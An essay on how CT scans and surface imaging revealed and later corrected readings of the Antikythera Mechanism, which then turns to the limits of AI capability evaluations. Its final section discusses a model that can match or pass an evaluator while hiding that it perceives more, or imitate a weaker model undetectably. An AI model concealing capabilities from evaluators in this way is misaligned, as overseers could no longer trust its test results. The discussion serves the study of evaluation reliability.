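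Because the plates are not flat, any one flat slice shows only a small patch of lettering clearly, and a letter that is legible at one depth can disappear in a parallel slice 20 microns away. The best depth also varies unpredictably, with some letters clearest near the bottom of the grooves and others close to the surface of the plate. The reader therefore has to keep moving and tilting the slice by hand, often for each letter or small group of letters, and wait for the image to redraw.

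For Fragment B, the 2008 team exported sixty slices at intervals of 70 microns, covering about four millimetres of depth. They loaded these into Photoshop as layers and traced whatever was visible in each. For difficult passages they added slices as little as 15 microns apart, bringing the total to several hundred. A reader can also mask the illegible parts of each layer to combine the best patches from different depths into a single picture, which approximates a slice that bends with the plate.

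CT is the only way to read the letters inside the fragments, many of which are well preserved. Current Epigraphy's *Inscriptions on the Antikythera Mechanism (1)* (2008) explains that the best-preserved text is on surfaces that other parts had protected from the sea. Some of these surfaces are still inside the fragments. CT also helps with exposed text on corroded surfaces, because the outlines of the letters are often clearer a little deeper in the material. But where the engraving was shallow or the corrosion went deep, parts of letters are invisible at every depth.

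### Relighting the surface

PTM works only on surfaces that a camera can photograph. The camera and the fragment stay still while a lamp lights the fragment from a series of directions, and the camera takes one photograph for each direction. A faint groove may cast a shadow in only a few of the photographs.

Software then fits a simple formula to each pixel, relating its brightness to the direction of the light. With these formulas, it can calculate how the surface would look under a lamp in any position, including positions the photographers never used. A reader can move this imaginary lamp on the screen and watch the shadows change.

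The software can also change how the surface appears to reflect light. The corroded bronze is dull, which makes shallow relief hard to see, so one setting calculates how the same surface would look if it were as shiny as obsidian or polished metal. Another exaggerates the changes in brightness as the lamp moves, which no real lamp could do. Freeth and Jones note that PTM can also remove distracting stains and uneven colour, leaving only the shape.

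Allen and colleagues relied mostly on CT but preferred PTM for badly distorted outer surfaces and for a few fragments whose CT scans were unclear. They describe PTM as closer to an epigrapher's normal work, since the reader sees a lit surface instead of ghostly outlines in a slice. Reading the improved images still took judgment, and they recommend long practice and a second reader to avoid misreadings.

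### The first results, 2006

Freeth, Bitsakis and colleagues published their first results in *Nature* in November 2006, about a year after the scans. In *Decoding the ancient Greek astronomical calculator known as the Antikythera Mechanism*, they reported that they had doubled the amount of deciphered text.

The most useful new phrase was "spiral divided into 235 sections", from the text on the back cover. Wright had already worked out from the metal that the upper back dial was a spiral, not Price's set of rings. The phrase supported Wright and gave the number of divisions. The scans supplied separate evidence for both. They showed a small device that slid along the dial's pointer, guided by a pin in the spiral groove, which showed the user which turn of the spiral to read. They also revealed 34 marks on the surviving part of the scale, whose spacing implied 235 divisions for the complete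 dial.

The lower back dial gave a similar result. The team calculated from its 48 surviving divisions that it had 223 in total, the number of months in the eclipse cycle, and 223 also appears in the back cover text. Such agreement is stronger evidence than the argument for 127 teeth, because the written number and the spacing of the marks are independent.

The team found 16 of the abbreviated eclipse signs, which they called glyphs, between the divisions of the lower dial. A glyph contains the Greek letter sigma for the Moon (*Selene*), eta for the Sun (*Helios*), or both. The team compared the pattern of the 16 glyphs with modern calculations of eclipses between 400 and 1 BC and found 121 starting dates whose eclipse sequences matched it exactly. They then inferred 35 missing glyphs, at positions where at least 99% of those sequences had an eclipse. The metal that would have carried these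 35 is lost, so no scan has shown them.

The scans also gave researchers a better way to count teeth. For each gear, they measured the angles from the centre to the remains of the tooth tips. They compared these with the angles for N evenly spaced teeth, which are θ, θ + 360°/N, θ + 2 × 360°/N and so on, where θ is the angle of the first tip. The best value of N gives the smallest root mean square difference between the measured and predicted angles. When the centre of the gear was unclear, the software varied its position as well. Sometimes more than one count fitted, so the researchers referred to a best "solution or solutions".

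With the new counts, the team proposed a gear scheme that used every surviving gear except the one in Fragment D. It needed only five lost gears, four of which earlier researchers had already suggested. In this scheme, the large gear at the back, which had no purpose in any previous model, carried the pin-and-slot device for the Moon's uneven motion.

They were more careful about the planets. The front cover text contained the Greek word for a stationary point, the moment when a planet seems to stop before changing direction, and they took this as support for the idea that the machine displayed planets. But no planetary gears survive, and they wrote that it was unclear whether the front dial showed any planetary positions.

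### Month names and a mistaken dial, 2008

The second paper, published in 2008, dealt with the dials on the back. Its main advance came from reprocessing the existing scans. X-Tek had improved the software that turns radiographs into a density map, and the new maps had higher resolution and a wider range of contrast.

Each of the 235 divisions on the upper spiral once held the name of a month, split over two or three lines. About a third of the spiral survives, and the researchers found traces of writing in 49 divisions, in some cases a single letter. Hardly any of these traces were enough to identify a month. But the names recur from year to year, so once the researchers understood the calendar's structure, they worked out which divisions must contain the same name and combined their letters to identify all twelve. The names belong to a regional calendar, which Ramsey links to Corinth or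 one of its colonies, such as Syracuse.

The method is powerful, but it depends on the readers being right about the calendar's structure. If they had been wrong, they would have combined letters from different months. Here they could check their assumption, because the combined letters had to spell real month names.

Here too, earlier cleaning destroyed writing that a scanner could later have read. Nearly all the month names are missing from the places where someone removed surface material to make the scale marks visible to the naked eye.

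The 2008 paper also corrected the 2006 one. A small dial inside the upper spiral is divided into four quarters. Earlier researchers had suggested that it showed a 76-year cycle of four 19-year cycles, and in 2006 the team reported that the scans confirmed the four quarters such a dial would need. By 2008 they had read the writing around it and found the names of athletic festivals, including the Olympic Games. The quarters represented the four years of the Games cycle. The 2006 observation was correct, but it fitted both explanations, and the team had treated it as support for the one they already had in mind. Researchers still think there may have been a 76-year dial elsewhere inside the spiral, but no trace of it survives.

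In the first version of the 2008 paper's supplement, one diagram left out some of the eclipse glyphs and another placed seven glyphs one month too early. Corrected diagrams replaced both in 2011.

### The edition of 2016 and the character counts

The texts printed in 2006 were provisional. The full edition the team had promised appeared in 2016 as a series of papers covering all the inscriptions. The editors worked almost entirely from the 2005 data. Some of the texts, such as the star calendar on the front, had not appeared in a new edition since Price's book.

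The edition also shows how certain each reading is. For most of the inscriptions, it is the first to use the standard signs of Greek epigraphy. Square brackets enclose lost letters that the editor has supplied, and a dot under a letter means its traces would be ambiguous without the context. Readers can therefore distinguish the text on the metal from the editor's suggestions.

Researchers learned more about the planets from the continuous text than they had from the scattered words. In 2006 the team thought that the phrases "golden little sphere" and "little sphere" on the back cover probably referred to the Sun and Moon. By 2012 Freeth and Jones had better readings of the same passage and concluded that the front dial almost certainly had pointers with little spheres for all five planets. The edition has the same interpretation. The text still does not show how the gears worked, and Jones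 says the evidence is insufficient to establish any particular reconstruction of them.

Most of the running totals of legible characters come from press coverage. The History Blog reports that readers published about 600 within months of the first few words in 1902. Greek News Agenda's *Unraveling the mysteries of the oldest computer of mankind* gives 923 letters and numbers by 1972. Sources give two slightly different figures for 2016, one of them in Paphitis's Associated Press report, *Decade of labor reveals philosopher's guide to the galaxy* (2016).

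| Date | Legible characters | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1902, within months of the discovery | about 600 | The History Blog |
| By 1972 | 923 | Greek News Agenda |
| 2006 | 2,160 | The History Blog |
| 2016 | 3,400 | The History Blog, Greek News Agenda |
| 2016 | about 3,500 | Paphitis |

These figures are approximate. A team member quoted in a 2006 History News Network report put the earlier total at over 1,000, not 923, and none of the reports explains whether a half-legible letter counts. The History Blog also says scholars have discovered 14,000 characters on the device. That must be an estimate of the original total, since both of the other sources describe the characters read by 2016 as a quarter of the original.

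Even so, about half the gain in legible characters came after the first publication, from better software and ten more years of reading. The number rose by 1,237 between 1972 and 2006, and by another 1,240 between 2006 and 2016 without any new scans of the fragments. This is weaker support for routine re-examination than it may seem, because the team had called its 2006 texts a work in progress and the later readers were finishing that work.

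The stored data also had an advantage over the record of an AI test, because a CT scan captures the whole fragment, whatever the operators are looking for. The 2005 team wanted to understand the gears, but the scans recorded the letters too. Mike Edmunds, one of the team's leaders, told Paphitis that they had not realised how much the new techniques would improve the text. The record of an AI test contains only the model's answers to the tasks the evaluators chose. Someone can regrade those answers years later, but if no task called for a certain skill, the record may contain no trace of it, and the only way to test for it is to run the model again.

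By 2016 the researchers believed they had read practically all the text on the surviving fragments. Their main hope for more was that archaeologists, who were diving at the wreck again, would find pieces the sponge divers had missed. The same scans were nevertheless processed again in 2018.

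## Later analyses of the same scans, and readings that were corrected

In 2005 the team scanned Fragment A, the largest piece, six times. For the last scan they lowered the X-ray energy, which let them move the fragment closer to the source and cut the pixel size from 101 microns to about 54. This scan should have given the sharpest view of the fragment, but the first attempt to turn it into a density map failed, and parts that should have been circular came out as twisted spirals. Freeth reported in 2014 that about 27 X-ray images had failed to record and that the fragment seemed to have moved during the scan. Attempts to correct for both problems had only partly worked.

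### Twenty-five missing images

Pakzad, Iacoviello and colleagues (2018), in *Improved X-ray computed tomography reconstruction of the largest fragment of the Antikythera Mechanism*, re-examined the original X-ray images. They compared images taken one full turn apart and found them identical except for random noise, so the fragment had not shifted. To find gaps in the sequence, they took the same horizontal line of pixels from every image and stacked the lines in order. There, any feature of the fragment traces a smooth curve as the fragment turns, and a missing image makes a step in the curve. They found steps at ten places close together, about a third of the way through the scan, and added blank images at each one until the curve was smooth, which showed that 25 images were missing rather than 27.

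Losing 25 of nearly 3,000 images did so much damage because the software assumed that the images were evenly spaced. The fragment turned continuously during the scan, since the operators feared that stopping and starting thousands of times would shake it too much. The missing images covered about three degrees of rotation, so every later image, two thirds of the scan, had the wrong angle relative to the earlier ones. Once the angles were corrected, it hardly mattered what filled the gaps. The researchers chose plain grey because it could not add any detail.

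The new images were only modestly better than those made by assuming 27 images were missing, but they settled two doubtful eclipse times. The glyphs on the eclipse dial give the hour as a Greek letter standing for a number. In one glyph, the hour could have been Α (1) or Δ (4), and it is now clearly Α.

Researchers first read the hour in the other glyph, with difficulty, as Η (8) from surface images. In 2014 Freeth changed it to Β (2) because of an indistinct CT image. Pakzad and colleagues found that one slice through their improved map still looks like a Β. But the plate is very uneven there, and when they tilted the slice to follow it, they could see the serif at the foot of the right-hand stroke of an Η. The first reading was correct, and the 2014 change was a mistake even though it came from a more powerful instrument. Freeth co-wrote the 2018 paper, so he was also correcting himself.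 The serif is the reason to accept the latest reading, since a later result about a glyph or an AI model is not automatically better.

### Disputed letters on the back plate

Each glyph on the eclipse dial has an index letter that refers to a paragraph elsewhere on the back plate. The paragraphs describe the size and colour of the eclipses and give directions, probably of winds. Each paragraph ends with the index letters of the eclipses it covers.

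In 2006, before anyone had a satisfactory text of these paragraphs, Freeth and colleagues suggested that the paragraphs were related to eclipses. They relied on three compass directions from Price's edition and two place names, Pharos and Spain, that they thought they had read themselves. Iversen and Jones (2019), in *The Back Plate Inscription and eclipse scheme of the Antikythera Mechanism revisited*, regard two of the directions and both place names as false readings. Two other researchers, working from a better text, found in 2007 that the suggestion was nevertheless right.

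Researchers then disagreed about how the paragraphs were arranged. In 2014 Freeth worked out that the index letters are in order of the Moon's latitude, its distance north or south of the Sun's path. He used this rule to predict the letters on the lost parts of the plate, and concluded that there had been six paragraphs about solar eclipses, on both sides of the eclipse dial. The 2016 editors accepted the rule but counted five paragraphs, all down the right side. Freeth defended his layout in 2019.

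The disagreement depended on a few damaged letters. One was the only trace left on its line. If it was an omega, it could be the index letter that the 2016 layout needed there. Freeth thought it was an omicron, which could not be an index letter. In that case, a whole paragraph must have been somewhere else.

Iversen examined the 2005 images again with Jones, who had been one of the 2016 editors. They found that neither side had read the crucial letters entirely correctly, but concluded that the 2016 layout was basically right. They also added a line of text that nobody had noticed before. In one word, Freeth and Charles Crowther had read a tau (Τ), apparently because the horizontal stroke sticks out to the left of the upright. Iversen and Jones read a gamma (Γ), because the stroke is too short for a tau and the letter stands too close to the one before it. The 2016 editors had printed a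 lambda in the same word as partly visible, but Iversen and Jones think it very unlikely that any of that letter survives, because the plate has broken away there.

More readings have followed from the same data. A conference abstract, *The Inscriptions of the Antikythera Mechanism Revisited*, mentions several made since 2016, some then unpublished. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science announced a talk on new readings of the back cover text, including the area around Fragment 19, the piece with the numbers 19, 76 and 223. These additions are small, but they show that there was still more to read in 2016, when researchers thought they had read practically everything.

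### The pin and slot

People can misunderstand mechanical parts they have seen, just as they can misread letters. Wright had identified a coupling but rejected the idea that it was a lunar mechanism. Freeth and colleagues later built much of their 2006 gear scheme around it.

The Moon moves faster when it is nearer the Earth, because its orbit is an ellipse. The Greek astronomer Hipparchos developed a theory of this variation in the second century BC, and the maker of the mechanism reproduced it with two gears, one on top of the other, with their centres about 1.1 mm apart. A pin on the first gear, 9.6 mm from its centre, fits into a slot in the second. As the first gear turns steadily, the pin pushes the second one round at a varying speed.

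Because the centres are in different places, the pin's distance from the centre of the second gear keeps changing. It is 9.6 − 1.1 = 8.5 mm at the nearest point and 9.6 + 1.1 = 10.7 mm at the farthest. The pin moves at a constant speed, so it turns the second gear faster when it is closer to that gear's centre. The second gear turns 9.6/8.5 = 1.13 times as fast as the first at the nearest point, and 9.6/10.7 = 0.90 times as fast at the farthest. Over a full turn, the second gear runs ahead of the first and then behind it by up to about 6.5 degrees. Hipparchos's two estimates of the Moon's variation would need 5.9 or 4.5 degrees. The team thought the difference was probably within the error of measuring such small distances on the scans.

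The coupling would still be slightly wrong if both gears turned on fixed axles. The Moon would then run fastest at the same place in the zodiac every month, whereas the real fast point drifts slowly round the sky. The maker solved this by mounting the two gears on a larger wheel that turns at the speed of the drift. That speed follows from the two cycles on the back dials. In a year the Moon goes round the zodiac 254/19 times. There are 235/19 lunar months in a year, and 223 lunar months contain 239 of the Moon's cycles from slow to fast and back. The fast point therefore moves at

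254/19 − (235 × 239)/(19 × 223) = 477/4,237 turns a year,

or one turn in just under nine years. The number 477 is 9 × 53, and 53 is prime, so one gear needs 53 teeth or a multiple of 53, for the same reason that the Moon's main train needs 127. The mechanism has two gears with 53 teeth. Such gears are awkward to make, and in the train that drives the eclipse dial their effects cancel out, so they would have been pointless without the lunar coupling. Freeth and colleagues called the count "powerful confirmation" of their model.

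Wright could see the main feature. Mainly, he lacked an interpretation of it. Better data also helped, since the counts of 53 came mostly from the new scans. People who test AI models can make the same kind of mistake if they record a model doing something unexpected and dismiss it as luck or a fault in the test.

### The holes under the calendar ring

A circle of small holes lies under the ring of Egyptian months on the front dial. A pin through the ring and into one of the holes probably held the ring in place. The Egyptian year had exactly 365 days, about a quarter of a day too short, so the user could keep the calendar in step with the Sun by moving the ring one hole every four years. This would require 365 holes. In 2006 Freeth and colleagues reported that the spacing of the holes matched what they expected for 365, with a possible range of 363 to 365.

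Only 81 of the ring's holes survive, less than a quarter of the circle, and cracks divide them into eight sections. Budiselic, Thoeni and colleagues (2020), in *The Antikythera Mechanism – Evidence of a Lunar Calendar*, objected that scholars had assumed a 365-day ring without checking it. They measured the position of each hole on the CT images, then used estimates of the average gap between holes and the circle's radius to calculate how many holes the complete ring had. They proposed 354, the number of days in twelve lunar months.

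On a circle with a radius of 77.3 mm, 365 holes would be 1.33 mm apart and 354 holes would be 1.37 mm apart. That difference is too small to see between two neighbouring holes, but over the longest unbroken section, which has 37 holes, it adds up to about 1.5 mm.

In *An improved calendar ring hole-count for the Antikythera mechanism* (2024), Woan and Bayley, two physicists at the University of Glasgow, reanalysed the same measurements. They calculated how probable each number of holes was, given the measured positions and a model of how those positions came about. They assumed that the maker spaced the holes evenly around a circle, apart from random errors, and that each broken section had since shifted and rotated by an unknown amount. They excluded two sections because each has only one hole, which left 79 holes and 22 unknown quantities.

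The analysis also treated errors in the holes' distance from the circle's centre separately from errors in their spacing along the circle. The first were about 0.03 mm and the second about 0.13 mm. The maker may have scratched a circle into the metal to guide the punch, then measured each gap separately. Treating the two errors separately cuts the uncertainty in the hole count to about a third, because the holes' closeness to a true circle fixes its radius more precisely.

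| Analysis | What they used | Estimate | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeth and colleagues, 2006 | Spacing of the holes | 365 | 363 to 365 |
| Budiselic and colleagues, 2020 | Average gap and radius | 354 proposed | 346.8 to 367.2 (99%) |
| Woan and Bayley, 2024 | 79 holes in six sections | 355.2 | 351.6 to 358.9 (99%) |
| Woan and Bayley, 2024 | Without the holes next to cracks and the shortest sections | 354.1 | 350.3 to 358.0 (99%) |

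The range Woan and Bayley quote for the 2020 analysis includes 365. Their own ranges exclude it but do not narrow the count to one number. With all the usable holes, 355 has a probability of 28% and 354 has 19%. Without the doubtful holes, 354 is the most probable, at 27%. The 2006 range does not overlap with either of theirs, so the stated uncertainty must be too small in at least one of the analyses.

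Some specialists dispute the result. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Gravitational Wave Scientists Are Unraveling the Mysteries of the World's Oldest Analog Computer*, Freeth called the conclusion "just wrong", because the machine already has a more precise lunar calendar and would not need another. His objection depends on what the maker would have wanted. Edmunds saw no obvious reason to doubt the figure of 354 but was not convinced that the holes represented a lunar calendar, since it is unclear how they would relate to the markings on the ring above.

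Voulgaris, Mouratidis and Vossinakis (2025), in *Reconstructing the Antikythera Mechanism's Central Front Dial Parts*, insist that the ring had 365 holes because it could not work properly as an Egyptian calendar with any other number. That argument assumes the ring was an Egyptian calendar, so it can't be used to test whether it was. Their stronger point is that Fragment C is bent and twisted, so measurements of it are only approximate. If the ring had shrunk evenly, the estimated count would stay the same, because the gaps between holes and the radius would have shrunk together. But if the surviving arc had bent slightly more tightly while the gaps kept their length, the estimate would be too low. At the gap Woan and Bayley found, 365 holes would need a radius of about 79.5 mm. They measured 77.3 mm, so a change of less than 3% would be enough to turn 365 into 355.

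Woan and Bayley did not include bending within a section in their model. They expected any serious problem with the model to cause a systematic mismatch between the predicted and measured positions, and they saw none. But an arc that had bent evenly into a tighter circle might not produce a mismatch. The holes' current positions fit a ring of about 355 holes much better than one of 365, but it remains unclear how closely the corroded metal matches the original. The uncertainty of one or two holes does not account for this, just as the error bar on an AI test score usually reflects the number of tasks and not whether they were the right tasks.

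### Gears that would jam

The same doubt applies to the gears. In 2011 Edmunds used the CT scans to measure how far the gear teeth are from their ideal positions. He found random errors in all the gears, and some also had a regular error that rises and falls once around the wheel, as it would if the axle were off centre. He calculated that the calendar and eclipse pointers would have been accurate enough to be useful, but that the errors in the Moon pointer would have hidden the variation that the pin and slot produced. He concluded that the mechanism was more of an educational display than a tool for precise prediction.

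Edmunds did not consider whether the teeth could mesh. Szigety and Arenas (2025), in *The Impact of Triangular-Toothed Gears on the Functionality of the Antikythera Mechanism*, wrote a program that simulates the contact between pairs of gears. The mechanism's teeth are triangular, which makes the driven gear speed up and slow down a little as each tooth engages. In the simulation, with perfectly made gears, the Moon pointer typically strayed by only about 0.6 degrees.

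Szigety and Arenas then added errors like those Edmunds had measured. One jam stops the whole machine, because a single input drives all the gears. They therefore allowed each of the 15 pairs to fail in no more than 1% of trials, which still gives the whole mechanism up to a 1 − 0.99¹⁵ = 14% chance of failing. They tested four sets of errors that Edmunds had proposed. With the second mildest, which he thought the mechanism could probably have matched, one pair jammed in 168 of 200 trials. When they used the errors he had measured on the individual gears, the simulation jammed in 90% of 30 runs. On average, the gears for the Moon stopped after 129 days of simulated time and those for the eclipse dial after 121.

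Szigety and Arenas think that either the mechanism never worked or its original errors were smaller than those in the scans. They prefer the second explanation because it seems unlikely that anyone would build something so complicated that did not work. Corrosion may have deformed the gears, the scans may be too coarse to show exactly where a tooth ends, and many gears are incomplete. Their simulation cannot show which explanation is right, and it depends on choices they call speculative, such as how much of the regular error comes from an axle being off centre. However, some of their simplifications make the mechanism more likely to work in the simulation, because they assumed perfectly flat, circular gears with symmetrical teeth.

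If they are right, Edmunds's figures are too pessimistic, but the Moon pointer may still have been too inaccurate for its purpose. With the largest errors that still let the simulated gears turn, the pointer typically strayed by about 9.5 degrees, more than the 6.5-degree variation that the pin and slot was supposed to show. The errors in the original mechanism would have to be well below that maximum for a user to notice the variation.

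### The missing front

In 2021 Freeth and five colleagues published a computer reconstruction of the gears that would have moved the five planets on the front dial. None of those gears is known to survive, whereas the readings and measurements concern metal that still exists. The team started from the periods given in the front cover text, 462 years for Venus and 442 years for Saturn. For the missing periods, they looked for values that were accurate, that a Greek astronomer could have calculated, and that suited gears of a practical size. Then they designed a system to fit the available space.

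The evidence for any planetary display is indirect. Voulgaris, Mouratidis and colleagues (2024), in *Is there something missing from the Antikythera Mechanism?*, list four kinds: the text on the front cover and the text on the back cover, which both name the planets; Fragment D, which contains a gear whose position is uncertain; and the pillars and other remains on the largest gear, which show that something was mounted on it. They do not find this sufficient, and think the front had pointers only for the Sun and Moon, with the planets represented by circles engraved on a disc.

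Voulgaris and colleagues base part of their argument on the back cover text, which has about seven sentences on the Moon display, about three on the Sun and only one on each planet. More than half of the text is missing, so relying on these counts is risky. The text mentions a little sphere immediately after the circle of Saturn. Most scholars take it for Saturn's marker, but Voulgaris and colleagues think it could be the golden sphere of the Sun. Their reading is possible, but it requires more explanation than the usual one.

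The evidence allows different reconstructions of Fragment D. In Freeth's, its gear belongs to Venus, while Voulgaris and colleagues use it to follow the Moon's crossings of the Sun's path, which determine when eclipses can happen. Wright considers any reconstruction of the front less secure than one of the back, because less of the front survives. A successful computer model shows that a design could have worked, but several designs might. The 2025 studies still used the 2005 X-ray data or measurements taken from it. A sharper scan might help with the bent ring or the worn teeth, but it could not show gears that are still on the seabed or have dissolved.

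### The canals of Mars

The 2016 editors printed a lambda where the plate had broken away, which may be an example of the wishful thinking that Allen and colleagues warned about in the same edition. Most corrections to the inscriptions have been small. Better images have made far more of the text readable, whereas better images of Mars showed that the canals observers had reported were not there.

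In 1877 the Italian astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli mapped a network of thin straight lines on Mars, which he called *canali* (channels). From the 1890s the American astronomer Percival Lowell drew hundreds more and argued that intelligent beings had dug them to carry water from the poles. Mars looks small and blurred in a telescope, and the lines were at the limit of what anyone could see. In 1903 Edward Maunder, an astronomer at Greenwich, published an experiment in which schoolboys copied pictures of Mars without canals. Some of the boys, sitting too far away to see the details clearly, drew straight lines.

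In 1909 Eugène Antoniadi looked at Mars through the 83-centimetre telescope at Meudon, near Paris, and saw irregular patches where smaller telescopes had shown lines. Some people remained unsure whether the canals existed until spacecraft photographed the planet up close. Mariner 4 photographed craters in 1965, and Mariner 9 mapped nearly the whole planet in 1971 and 1972 without finding any canals.

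Many people besides Schiaparelli and Lowell drew canals on Mars, but their number was not good evidence that the canals existed, because most of them had seen the earlier maps and knew what to look for. Similarly, two people grading an AI model's ambiguous answers usefully check each other only if neither knows which result the other expects.

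## What a failed test proves about a missing capability

The radiographs of 1971 showed no writing, although the fragments were full of it. An image that shows a letter is much stronger evidence than one that shows none because, unless someone has misread the image, the letter must be there. Likewise, passing a test proves that an AI model has the capability under the tested conditions, but failing proves only that this combination of prompt, tools, budget and grader did not bring it out.

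Programmers met this problem decades ago. Dijkstra (1970) wrote in *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* that testing works well "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". Even a simple program can carry out so many computations that trying them all would take millions of years. He proposed studying the program's structure and reasoning from it that the untested cases must work too.

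Knowing how an AI model was built is occasionally enough to rule out a capability. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. We can conclude from its architecture and training data that it cannot process sound. Few capabilities are so easy to rule out, and the argument is weaker for a system that can operate a computer, since it might find and run a transcription program.

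Gwern (2020) made Dijkstra's point about GPT-3: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that this holds for AI evaluations in general, because successes establish a lower bound on what a system can do but failures do not establish an upper bound. On CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tasks, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. With a new scaffold from the Naptime project, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it had several.

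Even a successful test can prove less than it seems to. GPT-3 would answer nonsense questions as if they made sense, saying, for example, that the sun has one eye. According to *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, Nick Cammarata of OpenAI blamed the prompt, which has to describe the AI before the conversation starts. With a suitable prompt, GPT-3 began to answer nonsense with "Yo be real". Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, then tried a similar prompt that also allowed "I don't know". GPT-3 sometimes answered "Yo be real" to meaningful questions, and "I don't know" to many easy ones. The earlier successes had proved that GPT-3 could reject a question. To show that it could tell sense from nonsense, a tester also had to check that it didn't reject meaningful questions.

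### What a run of failures rules out

Bad luck alone can make a capable model fail a test. If a model solves a problem on 2% of its attempts, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. A tester who stops at ten will usually report that the model cannot solve the problem. Reducing the chance of seeing only failures to 5% takes about 150 attempts.

The same arithmetic works in reverse. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, use it for small medical trials in which nobody suffers a certain side effect. If the true rate is π, the chance that *n* patients all escape is (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

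π = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an AI model fails all 100 of its attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true success rate is just under 3%. The limit is 26% after ten straight failures and 0.3% after a thousand. Statisticians approximate it as 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of attempts, and call this the rule of three. The 95% describes the method. If the true success rate were 3% or more, the model would fail all 100 attempts less than 5% of the time.

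A low success rate may offer little protection. If the true success rate is the highest that *n* failures leave open, someone else who makes *n* attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A hundred failures are therefore weak reassurance about an attacker who can make a hundred attempts and will recognise the one that works.

The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the evaluator's settings make the model produce the same answer every time, a hundred attempts provide no more evidence than one. More importantly, the result applies only to the evaluator's setup. If the prompt leaves out a necessary detail, or the model lacks a tool the task requires, every attempt will have the same fault.

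Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to have a capability or lack it. If the model has it and the setup works, each attempt has a 2% chance of success. But there is a one-in-five chance that a fault in the setup makes success impossible. After 150 failures, the probability that the model has the capability falls from 50% to about 19%, compared with about 5% if the setup were certain to work. As long as the setup might be faulty, further failures can never push the probability below one in six, because a fault would explain any number of them.

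Medical reviewers consider these two sources of doubt separately. When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. A trial in which nobody tests the patients' hearing will find no hearing loss, however many patients it includes.

A count of zero is stronger evidence when it covers more of the possible cases. *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99% of people report having had no burglary with one where only 10% do. The first result is much better evidence that burglary is rare. An AI evaluator cannot give such a percentage, because nobody can list all the prompts and scaffolds that someone might try.

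How much a failed test proves depends on *q*, the chance that a model with the capability would pass. If models without the capability always fail, each independent failure multiplies the odds that the tested model has it by 1 − *q*. One failure barely changes the odds if *q* is 2%, but cuts them to a tenth if *q* is 90%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out a more general version for tests that try to provoke harmful answers. In one example, a testing campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. A single failed campaign is then as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless answers on a fixed list of prompts, if the list provokes harm 0.1% of the time in the unsafe model and 0.05% in the safe one. A campaign that succeeded 90% of the time against both models would provide no evidence of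 safety when it failed.

Kaur also objects to dismissing clean results altogether. If a model gives no harmful answers on a benchmark of 520 prompts, the odds that its harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of about 14. The odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall by a factor of only 1.3. A clean result is therefore decent evidence about common behaviour but poor evidence about rare behaviour.

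This helps only if the evaluator can roughly estimate *q*. Kaur's success rates for the campaigns are illustrative, and an evaluator who has never found a capability cannot measure how often the test would find it. One way to estimate *q* is to run the test on models in which researchers have deliberately hidden a capability.

### An evaluator who cannot see the difference

Under-elicitation is a fault in how someone questions the model. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) instead examines the evaluator, the person or other model that judges the answers. An evaluator that cannot tell two things apart has to treat them the same way.

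Mahran sorts all the inputs an agent might receive, such as all possible prompts, into groups. Two inputs are in the same group if the agent cannot tell them apart. Mahran calls this grouping the agent's partition. One agent is at least as sharp as another if it separates every pair of inputs that the other separates. Often neither is sharper overall, because each notices differences that the other misses.

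The theory's one axiom is that an agent's behaviour depends on an input only through what the agent perceives. If P(*s*) is what the agent perceives when it receives input *s*, then any verdict it reaches is some function *g* of P(*s*). When P(*s*) = P(*s*′), *g*(P(*s*)) = *g*(P(*s*′)), so the agent must give both inputs the same verdict. For example, more pictures from the side would never help an agent tell apart the two four-cell blocks that look identical from the side and from above.

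To compare a model with its evaluator, Mahran defines an echo test. The evaluator sends an input and accepts any reply that it cannot distinguish from what it sent. The main result has two halves:

- If the model is at least as sharp as the evaluator, it can work out which of the evaluator's groups an input belongs to and reply with any member of that group. It can therefore pass every time, and it can also behave as if it noticed no more than the evaluator does.
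- If the model confuses two inputs that the evaluator separates, it gives both the same reply. No reply is acceptable for both, so it fails at least one of them.

Passing on every input proves that the model is at least as sharp as the evaluator, but doesn't show how much sharper it may be. A failure is harder to interpret because a sharp model may not be trying to pass or may misjudge what the evaluator will accept.

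Mahran's worked example uses twenty solutions to a problem. Each has a final answer from 0 to 9, and its reasoning is either valid or flawed. The evaluator is a judge who reads only the final answer, so the judge's partition has ten groups, each with one valid and one flawed solution. A second judge, who reads only the reasoning, can join the first. Four models then take the echo test:

| Model | First judge alone | Both judges |
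|---|---|---|
| Reads answer and reasoning, and reports both | Passes all 20 | Passes all 20 |
| Reads answer and reasoning, but always reports "valid" | Passes all 20 | Fails the 10 flawed solutions |
| Reads only the answer, and always reports "valid" | Passes all 20 | Fails the 10 flawed solutions |
| As above, but takes every 8 for a 3 | Fails the 2 solutions with answer 8 | Fails 11 |

The first judge cannot tell whether a model reads the reasoning, even by asking more or harder questions. Adding the second judge makes this possible, because a model that reads the reasoning can then prove it. In under-elicitation, by contrast, the evaluator would recognise a success but has not managed to produce one. The two problems need different remedies, and an evaluator who has only worked on prompts may still be unable to recognise a success.

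Even a sharper evaluation can miss a capability that a model hides. With both judges, the model that conceals what it reads gets exactly the same results as the one that never reads the reasoning. Mahran proves that if a model imitates a weaker one perfectly, no evaluator can tell them apart by their behaviour.

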